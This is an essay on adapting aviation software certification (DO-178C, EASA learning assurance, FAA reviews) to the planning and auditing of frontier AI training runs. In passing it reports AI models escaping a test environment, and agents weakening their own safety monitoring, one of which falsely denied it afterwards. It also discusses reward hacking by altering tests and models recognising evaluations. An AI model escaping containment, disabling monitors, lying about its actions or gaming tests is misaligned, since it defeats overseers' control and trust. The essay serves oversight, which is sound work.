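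The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed a warning to top executives months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. A written dissent report would have forced someone to answer the warning, but the people judging the answer would still have had a release date to meet.

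Dissent also depends on staff feeling able to write it. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever account is right, an authority that relied on internal dissent would want to protect the people who write it.

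### Plans under European and Californian rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, both from 2025, also require safety documents. These centre on a company-wide framework for handling severe risks, whereas aviation plans and OpenAI's safety cases each concern a particular project or run.

The EU code is voluntary. A developer can use it to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk", or do so another way, much as an aviation applicant can propose an alternative to DO-178C. If a developer signs the code, its framework must specify points during development when it will run lighter tests. Within five business days of confirming the framework, the developer sends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer also writes a report on each model, which the AI Office normally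 receives by the time of release.

California's SB 53, as enacted, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

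| Arrangement | What the plan covers | Who reads it | Can an outsider refuse it before work starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification plan | One software project | The aviation authority | Yes |
| OpenAI's guidelines | One reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's leaders, its oversight bodies and auditors | No |
| EU code | The company's approach, then a report on each model | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | No, though the Commission can act later under the AI Act |
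| SB 53 | The company's approach | The public and state officials | No, though the attorney general can sue over a breach |

Even in aviation, programmers can start writing code before the authority has agreed the plan. But the authority can refuse to approve the result, and few applicants would take that risk because they cannot sell an aircraft without approval. An AI authority's refusal to agree a plan would need a similar consequence, either a ban on starting the training run or power over the model's later use and release.

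OpenAI covers both sets of rules in one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might circumvent oversight, so the rules apply to little of training. OpenAI (2026) says its internal practices under the Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law requires. Other developers also rely on internal reviewers. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Google DeepMind sends its response plans to its own safety councils, and Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

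### Deciding which runs need a plan, and how detailed

An aviation authority decides how closely to examine software partly by its level, and setting that level requires knowing how the software will be used. The same few lines of code could be level A in a rudder limiter and level E in a reading light. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context". A frontier model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer will learn about only after release. Regulators have therefore used thresholds of computing or capability instead.

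The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models based on criteria such as data quality, number of users and benchmark results. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and imposes its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

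A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the network processes a token (a word or fragment of one), and about four more when the training code works out how to adjust that weight. The total is therefore roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A network with 100 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, uses about 10²⁵ operations. If a network uses only some of its weights for each token, the estimate counts only those weights.

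Training compute is easy to count but is a poor measure of danger. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and a small model can learn from a large one's answers. A short run of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks could also be more dangerous than a much longer run on translation.

Capability thresholds are closer to the hazard. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". But capability can't be tested until a model exists. OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might have critical hacking ability only on 7 August 2026, after training was under way. Forecasting can reduce this problem. Under the EU code, developers are already expected to estimate when they will reach the next tier of risk, and a cautious authority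 could require each plan to meet the rules for the tier above the forecast.

OpenAI has since suggested a measure that is easier to predict. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its proposal to use perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when developers must prove their safeguards work. Developers can forecast perplexity fairly well from the size of a training run. But the proposal does not include the first cutoff or the evidence a developer would need to pass.

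None of these thresholds is based on how the developer will use the model during training. The developer does know this, including whether the model can run code and how many staff will rely on the checkpoints. OpenAI already uses such information to set its monitoring. It monitors all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools for models of at least a certain capability, and for Astra it monitors every use with tools. An authority could use a computing threshold to decide who must write a plan, then base the depth of review on both expected capability and access. A model that only answers mathematics questions in a sealed system would need less scrutiny than an equally capable one that runs programs on the company's network.

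### Publishing, filing or approving the plan

An authority can require developers to publish their plans, file them confidentially, or wait for approval. Publishing takes little effort and lets employees and rivals notice when a company departs from its plan. But a public plan has to leave out much of what a reviewer needs, such as how the model weights are secured, and the developer does not have to respond to anyone who finds a fault in it.

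Filing the plan solves the problem of secrecy and lets officials ask questions, but the developer may treat their silence as consent. If a filed run later causes harm, the authority will have to explain why it had the plan and did not act on it.

Requiring approval gives the authority real influence, but it causes delay and takes many skilled staff. The authority also needs criteria for refusing a plan. An aviation official can point to an objective in DO-178C that the plan fails to meet. Nobody has a comparable list for training methods, so an official who refused one would often be replacing the developer's guess with their own. OpenAI favours industry-led standards and wants to start building them with or without government support. Such standards might eventually provide the list.

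Until then, it makes sense to divide the plan. The authority would approve containment, monitoring, stop conditions and the power to halt, which it can judge now because they resemble ordinary engineering. A weakness in these parts can also do harm before release. The developer would file the rest, including its data and training methods, and publish a summary. A fixed period for objections, perhaps 20 working days, would limit the delay.

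### How plans go wrong

The most common fault in these plans is likely to be vagueness. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, which protects the public from empty promises but also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise little. No one can prove that a developer failed to carry out "appropriate testing", so reviewers could reject any commitment if two informed people with the same records might disagree about whether the developer had kept it.

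Discoveries during training can also make a good plan outdated. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every test and training run in which a model used tools. Afterwards, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each paused job to decide which could safely resume.

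MIRI, a research institute that is pessimistic about current approaches, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that no list of scenarios and warning signs can be complete, because frontier AI will produce outcomes nobody could have expected. It proposes that developers estimate the total risk of an approach and halt it if the risk exceeds the benefits. That is a much harder calculation than any in an aviation plan. A more modest precaution is for the plan to require a pause in training whenever staff see a serious hazard that it doesn't cover.

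Developers can also rewrite their commitments. All 12 company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for updates, which are necessary because nobody could have written a lasting policy in 2023. But some changes loosen the rules. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

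Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its policy and dropped its original commitment to pause training unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would carry on and the world might be less safe. That may be true, but it means the promise was weakest in the situation it was written for, when stopping would require a sacrifice. The Next Web reported that the organisers of a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic unsafe cited the change.

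SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the company can still weaken the framework. In aviation, an applicant needs the authority's agreement to change its plan significantly, and an AI authority could apply the same rule to each training run. The developer could tighten its plan immediately but would need consent to loosen it before the run ended. This would also partly address Anthropic's argument about stopping alone, because the rule would bind every developer the authority supervised.

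### A specimen plan

The plan below is for an invented company, Larkfield, and an invented model, Tern. The training run is above the EU threshold but below California's.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Six weeks of reinforcement learning on a pre-trained checkpoint; about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in total, including pre-training |
| Capabilities and uses | Repairing faults in large programs, in sessions of up to eight hours. Forty Larkfield engineers will use checkpoints from week four |
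| Hazards | Improved hacking; escape from the sandbox; tampering with tests to raise the score; theft of the weights |
| Data and rewards | 60,000 programming tasks. Automatic tests give 90% of the score and a scoring model 10%. Staff rescore 500 attempts a week |
| Tests and pass marks | Weekly: no escapes in 3,000 attempts with a known weakness in the sandbox; at most 5 of 50 hacking tasks solved |
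| Stop conditions | A failed test; any contact with an outside network; a priority alert unanswered for 15 minutes; a serious hazard missing from this plan |
| Who may halt | Either duty engineer, the head of safety or the authority's assessor. Restarting needs the head of safety's signature and notice to the authority |
| Departures | Staff cannot reliably rescore sessions longer than four hours |
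| Changes | Larkfield may tighten the plan at once. The authority must agree before Larkfield loosens it |

A reviewer should question several entries. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean attempts in the escape test rule out only escape rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the model makes two million attempts during the run, 2,000 escapes would still be plausible, so Larkfield needs strong evidence that its sandbox would hold even if the model tried to leave. Larkfield should also justify the limit of five hacking tasks, for example with evidence that a model below it could not break into the company's own systems. Staff cannot check the scoring of the longest sessions, which Larkfield most wants to improve, so the reviewer could ask the company to cap sessions at four hours until they can.

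## Replacing requirements and traceable code with something an auditor can check

A training plan describes how a developer will make a model, but an auditor also has to check whether the result is what the developer intended. In aviation, the auditor compares code with requirements, both written by people. A frontier model's behaviour comes mostly from weights that nobody wrote, so this is where the aviation template fails most.

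### What an aviation auditor can conclude

A fictitious autopilot has a high-level requirement to disconnect when the pilot presses a button, or when the two main airspeed sensors disagree and the standby sensor, which would resolve the disagreement, has failed. The low-level requirements specify how many knots count as a disagreement, how often the computer compares the readings, and which output it sets.

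DO-178C requires recorded two-way links, called traceability, between the requirements at both levels, the code and the tests. An auditor can follow the links down from a requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so a missing link reveals a function the team forgot. The auditor can also follow them up from a line of code to find out why that line exists.

Testers write their tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would tend to confirm whatever the programmer had done, including mistakes. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code ran during those tests. According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022), code that never ran can point to an unintended function or to a gap in the requirements or tests. Suppose a programmer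 left in a maintenance mode that keeps the autopilot engaged regardless of sensor readings. No requirement mentions the mode, so no test turns it on, and the coverage report lists its lines as never run. The company then has to remove or justify them.

At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At level B, every decision must also come out both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The autopilot's decision has three conditions, and four tests are enough:

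| Test | Button pressed | Main sensors disagree | Standby sensor failed | Autopilot should disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the main sensors disagree, and their outcomes differ, so that condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the standby sensor in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the button. Trying every combination would take only eight tests here, but a decision with 20 conditions has over a million combinations. MC/DC can need as few as 21 tests for that decision.

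The extra tests find real mistakes. Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", so that the autopilot disconnects if the main sensors disagree or the standby sensor fails. One test with the button pressed runs every statement, and another with nothing wrong produces the opposite decision. The faulty code passes both but fails test 2, because it disconnects the autopilot when only the standby sensor has failed.

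From all these records, an auditor can conclude that the team built every required function, that each one works in the cases tested and, most importantly, that all the code has a purpose. The records cannot show that the requirements were right. For example, Boeing's MCAS, the flight control function involved in two 737 MAX crashes, had flawed requirements.

### Why learned weights break the links

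The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* identifies where traceability is lost when a component uses a neural network. Engineers can still write requirements for the aircraft, the system and the component. Normally they would then write more detailed requirements and show that these cover the level above, but a trained network takes the place of those detailed requirements. The network may consist of thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic, and nobody can derive those weights from the requirement above or identify which ones implement it. The same problem applies to frontier models, which have billions of weights.

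Structural coverage is still easy to measure for a neural network, but it is no longer very informative. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and every input runs nearly the same lines of code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite earlier work in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. A developer could therefore meet the coverage objective with a single test and learn almost nothing about what the network does with other inputs. Some large models send each token through only part of the network, but an auditor who knows which part ran still doesn't know what that part is for.

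DO-178C has a category for files, such as configuration tables, that change how software behaves without changing its code. A developer could try to avoid the problem by putting a network's weights in this category, but would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from them, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

The training objective is not a substitute for requirements, even though developers write it down and the training process follows it, because it is only a formula for scoring. In pre-training, the score measures how well the network predicts text on average, so a network can score very well and still fail every time in some rare situation. In reinforcement learning, a model that gets points when a program passes its tests can get them by repairing the program or by altering the tests. A requirement can forbid altering the tests, but a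 scoring formula allows it unless someone anticipated that trick.

Trained networks also complicate the safety assessment. The FAA notes that engineers analysing how a component might fail may be unable to identify a trained network's abnormal behaviour. They can still assign a software level, because that depends on how much harm a failure of the function would do, but they may not know which faults to guard against.

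### How a neural network can meet level D

Dmitriev and colleagues show that a trained network can nevertheless satisfy every DO-178C objective at level D, which applies when the worst failure would be minor. Their method depends on where the training takes place in the process:

1. Systems engineers write ordinary text requirements for what the network must do, such as how reliably it must detect debris on a runway.
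2. They train the network before the software process begins, and then freeze it.
3. The software team receives the network as a finished design. Because the design consists of simple arithmetic, programmers can write code directly from it.
4. Testers check the result against the text requirements.

In DO-178C terms, the network serves as the low-level requirements. The company would have to show at levels A to C that these are accurate, consistent and traceable, and reviewers cannot establish this for a network they do not understand. Those objectives do not apply at level D. The standard's tables on design, code and test coverage contain only three level D objectives. One concerns keeping software of different levels apart and another data files, and Dmitriev and colleagues exclude both from their case. The third requires tests to cover the high-level requirements, which people can check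 in the usual way.

The argument is sound, and useful to anyone who wants to fly a simple network soon. But the network is no easier to understand at level D than at level A. It passes at level D because the authority requires less of software that can do little harm. An AI developer could not use this result to support a claim about a model that might cause severe harm.

Dmitriev and colleagues find that a network at any level can meet the objectives for planning, configuration management, quality assurance and contact with the authority, since these hardly depend on the technology. An AI authority could adopt those parts of DO-178C with few changes.

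### Learning assurance

For more safety-critical networks, EASA has proposed learning assurance. Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) defines this as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with data it has not seen and remain stable when conditions vary.

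Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to code, and the right side goes up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole. EASA's process is shaped like a W because it has two Vs. In the first, the team sets requirements, prepares data, chooses the type of network and the training settings, trains the model, and tests it. In the second, engineers convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, working back up to the original requirements. They must verify it again because conversion can change its behaviour, for example when they round the weights to save memory.

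The process depends on the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the component will work. For a camera system that finds the runway, it might include ranges for distance, approach angle, daylight, visibility and image blur. The team uses the domain to decide what data to collect and to check for gaps. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. Five parameters with ten bands each produce 100,000 boxes, so collecting 100 images per box would mean 10 million images. Ten parameters would produce 10 billion boxes. EASA accepts that in most cases, judging whether the data is complete will take extensive expert work.

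Defining the domain is difficult. EASA's guidance did not give developers a standard table format for doing so, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes one.

EASA also moves traceability from the code to the data. The applicant has to trace each data set back to its source and show that every operation on it is reproducible. For safety-related uses, the final test data must share no examples with the training data. If the team changes the training after a poor result, the old test data may no longer be valid and may need replacing. AI developers who test successive checkpoints on the same benchmark would find this rule demanding.

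The most mathematical objective requires the applicant to give a limit on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error rate in training and the error rate in service. EASA gives one formula from statistical learning theory:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that models of this type could sort into two groups in every possible way, and it tends to grow with the number of weights.

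With d at 1,000, a million examples and δ at 5%, the gap is under about 9 percentage points. If d is a million, the bound rises to 83 points, which is useless. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion examples, even though a network with that d is tiny beside a frontier model. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. Applicants can instead calculate a bound from a large separate test set, whatever the size of the model, but they are then relying on the statistics of testing, with the limits of the 3/n rule.

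EASA restricts where applicants may use these methods. Its 2024 paper would initially bar components trained on labelled examples from levels A and B, and limit those trained on unlabelled data to level D. The paper accepted only models frozen at approval and left reinforcement learning for later.

### Where the rules and the standard stand

The FAA and EASA both began dealing with AI projects before general rules were in place. The FAA works with companies through issue papers written for each project. According to EASA's second AI roadmap, published in 2023, EASA has applied its concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product.

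EASA is now drafting general rules for AI in European aviation. Its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

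In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with a person at a distance or with nobody present. Comments closed on 12 August.

The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control is late. SAE International, a US-based standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, as ARP6983 for SAE and ED-324 for EUROCAE. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), record about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

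The draft of the first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only when the safety assessment assigns level C or lower. Reinforcement learning, which gives frontier models much of their skill at long tasks, has to wait for a second edition, and the committee's study of what covering it would require is due in mid-2027. An AI authority therefore cannot expect to borrow a finished aviation standard soon.

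### What a general-purpose model lacks

Aviation's methods for machine learning assume that a component does a stated job in a stated range of conditions and does not change after approval. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. Engineers can examine learned AI as a finished design, but for learning AI they would have to assess the learning process itself, which the FAA treats as a research problem.

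A released frontier model's weights usually stay the same while customers use it, but its behaviour can depend on the documents it reads, the results its tools return and any notes it keeps from earlier sessions. The developer also replaces the model often. The FAA requires safety assurance for every new version of a learned component and accepts that this will limit how often companies can update. An AI developer whose staff use a series of checkpoints during training could not fully assess each one.

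The operating domain is harder to define. Engineers can list the conditions that affect a runway camera and collect images for each. Nobody can list them for an agent that writes software, because they include any program, any tool and any instruction a user might give. Without the list, the team cannot show that its test data is complete, and a good test result does not show how the agent will perform in untested conditions.

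An authority could recover some of this by approving uses of a model one at a time. A company that uses a model to sort aircraft maintenance reports could describe the reports, collect a fair sample and measure the model's errors on it. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what a system should not be used for, which would suit a general-purpose model well. But approving uses does little about risks during training and internal deployment.

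### Behaviour specifications as requirements

A frontier model's closest equivalent to high-level requirements is a document in which its developer describes how it should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models that gives reasons as well as instructions.

On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style because it believes more capable models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

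Such a document does poorly against DO-178C's criteria for requirements. Requirements have to be verifiable, but two assessors reading the same transcript could easily disagree about whether a model showed care. They also have to be consistent, but honesty and harm minimisation will sometimes conflict, and the model has to weigh them. An aviation reviewer who found that kind of conflict in an autopilot's requirements would send them back.

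The documents are still worth having. Without such a document, a developer can describe almost any behaviour as surprising but acceptable. Once a company has published a rule against deceiving users, an auditor who finds deception can record it as a failure without arguing about whether it was one. Developers could make their documents more useful by writing testable requirements under each value, as aviation engineers do when they derive low-level requirements from high-level ones. They should start with the few rules whose breach would be most dangerous.

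"Do not weaken monitoring" is a good candidate, but the rule needs more detail. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported that OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. A rule that doesn't specify who may give permission makes this kind of error more likely. A better version would forbid a model to disable, delay, filter or mislead a monitor unless a named person has approved that specific change in writing.

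### Whether training instils the specification

A programmer can point to the lines of code that implement a requirement, but an AI developer can only train a model on material related to a rule and check whether the model's behaviour follows it. An auditor needs to know whether the behaviour also follows the rule in situations unlike those in training, and the evidence on this is mixed.

The encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), in which Anthropic researchers experimented on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Giving advice is quite different from behaving well under temptation, so the training had carried over. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

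In the same experiments, the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, which improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. An outsider who saw only the test score would have concluded that the training had worked.

Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

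The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training can carry over, in older models and on particular tests, while Lindsey described what often happens across a wider range of attempts. Lindsey gave a summary judgement in a statement of priorities, which offers less detail to examine than an experiment. But his account is more recent, and he had no obvious reason to understate how well his employer's methods work. It is the safer starting assumption for an auditor. A developer that claims its training has instilled a rule should have to show that the rule holds in situations that differ from the training, using tests the training team has never seen. EASA's rule on separate test data already requires something similar of much simpler networks.

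The training that transferred best taught advice, reasons and examples of character, while training on the specific test cases did not transfer. A model may therefore learn more from explanations than from precise rules, which complicates using specifications as requirements because precise rules are easier to audit. A developer could use explanations for training and reserve a separate list of precise requirements, with its test cases, for the auditor.

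### Data records, safety cases and interpretability

Records of training data and rewards can restore part of the traceability. The developer links each important rule to the training tasks meant to teach it, to the scoring and to the tests. An auditor can then find rules that nobody tried to teach. The auditor can also sample training tasks and ask what each is for and which behaviour it rewards. A reviewer can find serious faults this way, such as a task in which a model scores higher by switching off a log, without understanding the model's weights.

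This is the nearest equivalent to showing that no code lacks a purpose, but it is much weaker because it covers only what the developer put into training, and the model may have learned something else. It is also realistic only for the later stages of training. The invented company Larkfield could review a good share of its 60,000 programming tasks, but nobody could assign a purpose to every page of pre-training text.

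Safety cases help by making the reasoning explicit. The developer states a claim, such as "this model cannot disable its monitors during training", and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Apollo Research has proposed four claims for assessors to examine in a training run. An auditor can see which claims depend on the model behaving well and which would hold even if it behaved badly, though the format does not make a weak claim stronger. Similarly, under EASA's approach to small networks, engineers who cannot open the "black box" far enough have to deal with the remaining risk in some other way.

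For a frontier developer, the alternative to relying on the model's behaviour is usually conventional software around the model. A permission system that stops the model from changing its monitors has requirements, readable code and tests, so an auditor could apply much of DO-178C to it. That is a strong reason to put the most important safety requirements on the surrounding system wherever possible, and to rely on the model's good behaviour as a second line of defence.

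Interpretability research, which aims to explain what happens inside a network, could eventually give AI auditors more of what aviation auditors get from reading code. Anthropic has already used readings of internal activity to look for test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, so the FAA's roadmap is now too pessimistic in saying that nothing beyond a trained system's inputs and outputs can explain its internal workings. But these tools are better at finding something the researcher is looking for than at showing that nothing else is there, and nobody can account for all the weights of a frontier model the way an aviation auditor can account for every line of a program.

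### Two trace tables

The first table follows the fictitious autopilot requirement from the need that led to it down to the finished code, and back.

| Link | What the auditor can examine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft need to high-level requirement | Safety assessment: the autopilot must not fly on an airspeed that nobody can confirm. Requirement: disconnect if the main sensors disagree and the standby sensor has failed, or if the pilot presses the button | Evidence, though it depends on engineers' judgement |
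| High-level to low-level requirements | A difference over 10 knots counts as disagreement; the computer checks 20 times a second | Evidence |
| Low-level requirements to code | Twelve lines of source code, reviewed by a second engineer | Evidence |
| Requirements to tests | Tests of every requirement, including the four MC/DC cases, with results | Evidence |
| Code back to requirements | Coverage report: every line ran, and each traces to a requirement | Evidence |

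The second table does the same for Tern, the model that Larkfield is training to repair software. The entries are invented, but a developer could produce records like these today.

| Link | What the auditor can examine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard to rule | Hazard analysis: a model that weakens monitoring could conceal other harm. Rule: do not weaken monitoring | Evidence, though it depends on judgement |
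| Rule to testable requirement | Never disable, delay, filter or mislead a monitor unless the duty engineer has approved that change in writing | Evidence |
| Requirement to training tasks | 2,000 tasks in which switching off a log would save time; Tern scores zero if it does so | Evidence of what Larkfield tried to teach |
| Training tasks to weights | Nothing that identifies where or whether Tern stored the rule | Hope |
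| Requirement to tests | 6,000 runs in situations unlike the training tasks, with no violations | Evidence against failure rates above about 1 in 2,000 in similar situations |
| Tests to real use | Tern may recognise the tests, and engineers will give it work that nobody tested | Hope, until records of actual use accumulate |
| Weights back to a purpose | Interpretability checks for a few known kinds of deception | Mostly hope |
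| Requirement to permission system | Tern's account cannot change the monitoring server; code and test results | Evidence |

An auditor should not accept one kind of row as a substitute for another. Larkfield might present its 2,000 training tasks as proof that Tern follows the rule, but they prove only that the company tried to train it to. The 6,000 clean tests are better evidence, but they could easily miss a situation that arises in one in 100,000 of Tern's tasks, even if Tern always breaks the rule there.

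The permission system is the strongest link in the second table, and it works regardless of what Tern has learned. But some engineers will want Tern to repair the monitoring software itself, which requires the access the system was meant to deny. Larkfield could let Tern propose changes on a separate copy and require a person to review and install them. The reviewer would again be reading ordinary code, and could ask why each line is there.

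## Auditing a model while it is being trained

Larkfield's trace table would be of little use if nobody outside the company opened it until Tern was finished. By then the company would have spent its computing budget, forty engineers would have worked with the model for weeks, and any fault in the training tasks would already have shaped the weights. Aviation authorities address the same problem by holding the development and verification reviews early enough for an applicant to correct its methods as well as its product. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily began letting outsiders examine their models and records at a comparable point.

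### How a development or verification review runs

The 2003 FAA order concentrates on visits rather than desk reviews, because reviewers on site can question the engineers and see the tools and test equipment. A visit runs as follows:

1. At least six weeks ahead, the leader of the review team contacts the applicant and proposes an agenda. The team needs someone who knows software engineering and quality assurance, and someone who knows the system's safety assessment.
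2. At least four weeks ahead, the leader writes to the applicant with a list of the objectives the team will assess. The letter asks for the responsible managers, developers and testers to be available, and suggests that the applicant assess itself first.
3. At least ten working days ahead, the applicant sends its plans, and every reviewer reads them before arriving.
4. On site, the applicant describes the system, the state of the work and its progress on earlier problems. The reviewers then examine the records.
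5. In an exit briefing, the reviewers present their results and tie each one to a specific objective or rule. The applicant can take several days to reply.
6. Within six weeks, the leader sends the applicant a written report.

Both reviews normally wait until about half of the relevant work exists, and reviewers must be able to follow that half from end to end. A company would be ready for a development review if it had taken half its requirements through design and code and checked the results, but not if it had written every requirement and no code.

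Reviewers then sample threads to follow through the project's records. The longest thread in the order runs from a system requirement through the software requirements, design, source code and object code (the compiled program) to the test cases, procedures and results. Suppose a reviewer follows the rudder limiter's interpolation rule and finds that its test passed on version 4 of the code, while the company is now on version 6. The old result may still be correct, but the reviewer will want to know how many other results come from old versions and why the quality assurance staff did not notice.

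If reviewers check 30 randomly chosen threads and find no faults, up to about 10% of all threads could still have faults, by the 3/n rule. Reviewers are more likely to find faults if they pick places where they expect trouble, such as code that changed late, but then they can't treat the sample as representative.

### Grading the findings

The FAA order divides review results into findings and optional observations. For each finding, the reviewer records the exact version of every item examined, the approach taken and why the objective was not satisfied. The record has to be detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct the reasoning years later.

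The order's account of the reviews does not require a company to stop work while a finding is open, and the company can keep coding at its own risk. But it has to report its progress at the next visit, and it is not ready for the verification review until its requirements, design and code are complete, reviewed and under configuration control. Any question that needs a new interpretation of the rules goes into an issue paper. Before certification, the applicant must resolve these papers with the FAA and deal with every open action. The main pressure to fix problems therefore comes from the need for final approval.

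That is tolerable in aviation because unfinished flight software sits on a test bench. A model can do harm while it is still in training, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so an AI authority would need a third grade for faults that cannot wait. If an auditor found that some of Tern's sandboxes could reach the open internet, Larkfield would have to pause them that day. If staff had skipped a week of rescoring, Larkfield could continue training but would have to complete the missed rescoring before engineers started using the checkpoints. A badly organised incident log would be recorded as an observation.

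### Events that trigger an audit

Software development has a recognisable halfway point, but a reinforcement learning run has no point at which design ends, because the developer may add tasks, repair the scoring and change the model's tools until the run stops. An authority could define "half complete" as half of the planned computing, which is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of risk.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list four ways to time a visit: when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced. They recommend a targeted investigation after any serious incident or material change. For a training run, the events could include:

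- a new source of rewards, or a large new set of tasks
- a checkpoint that performs much better than the plan forecast
- the first use of a checkpoint by staff outside the training team
- access to a new tool or network
- an incident, or a restart after a pause

Larkfield plans to let its engineers use Tern from week four of a six-week run. The end of week three is a good date for the main audit, since half of the training is complete and few people yet depend on the model. The FAA's notice periods would be too long here. If the authority gave six weeks' notice when the run began, its auditors would arrive as training ended. In the training plan, the two sides would have to set the audit date and name the staff involved. They would also have to agree in advance how an auditor could come sooner.

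The auditor could next hold an equivalent of the verification review, once Larkfield has documented its release tests and run about half of them. The auditor would check that the tests match the plan and that nobody has changed them since seeing the first results.

### What an auditor can inspect

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in simulated settings called environments, and a grader scores each attempt. The environments and graders are probably the most useful records for an auditor, because people can read them, unlike the weights.

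| Record | What the auditor looks for | A thread to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Unexplained sources; examples of behaviour the plan forbids | Choose one data set and find out who added it and what the filters removed |
| Environments and graders | Ways to score well without doing the task | Choose a task, read its highest-scoring attempts and have a person score them again |
| Checkpoints | Behaviour that changes as training continues | Run the same tests on checkpoints from weeks one, two and three |
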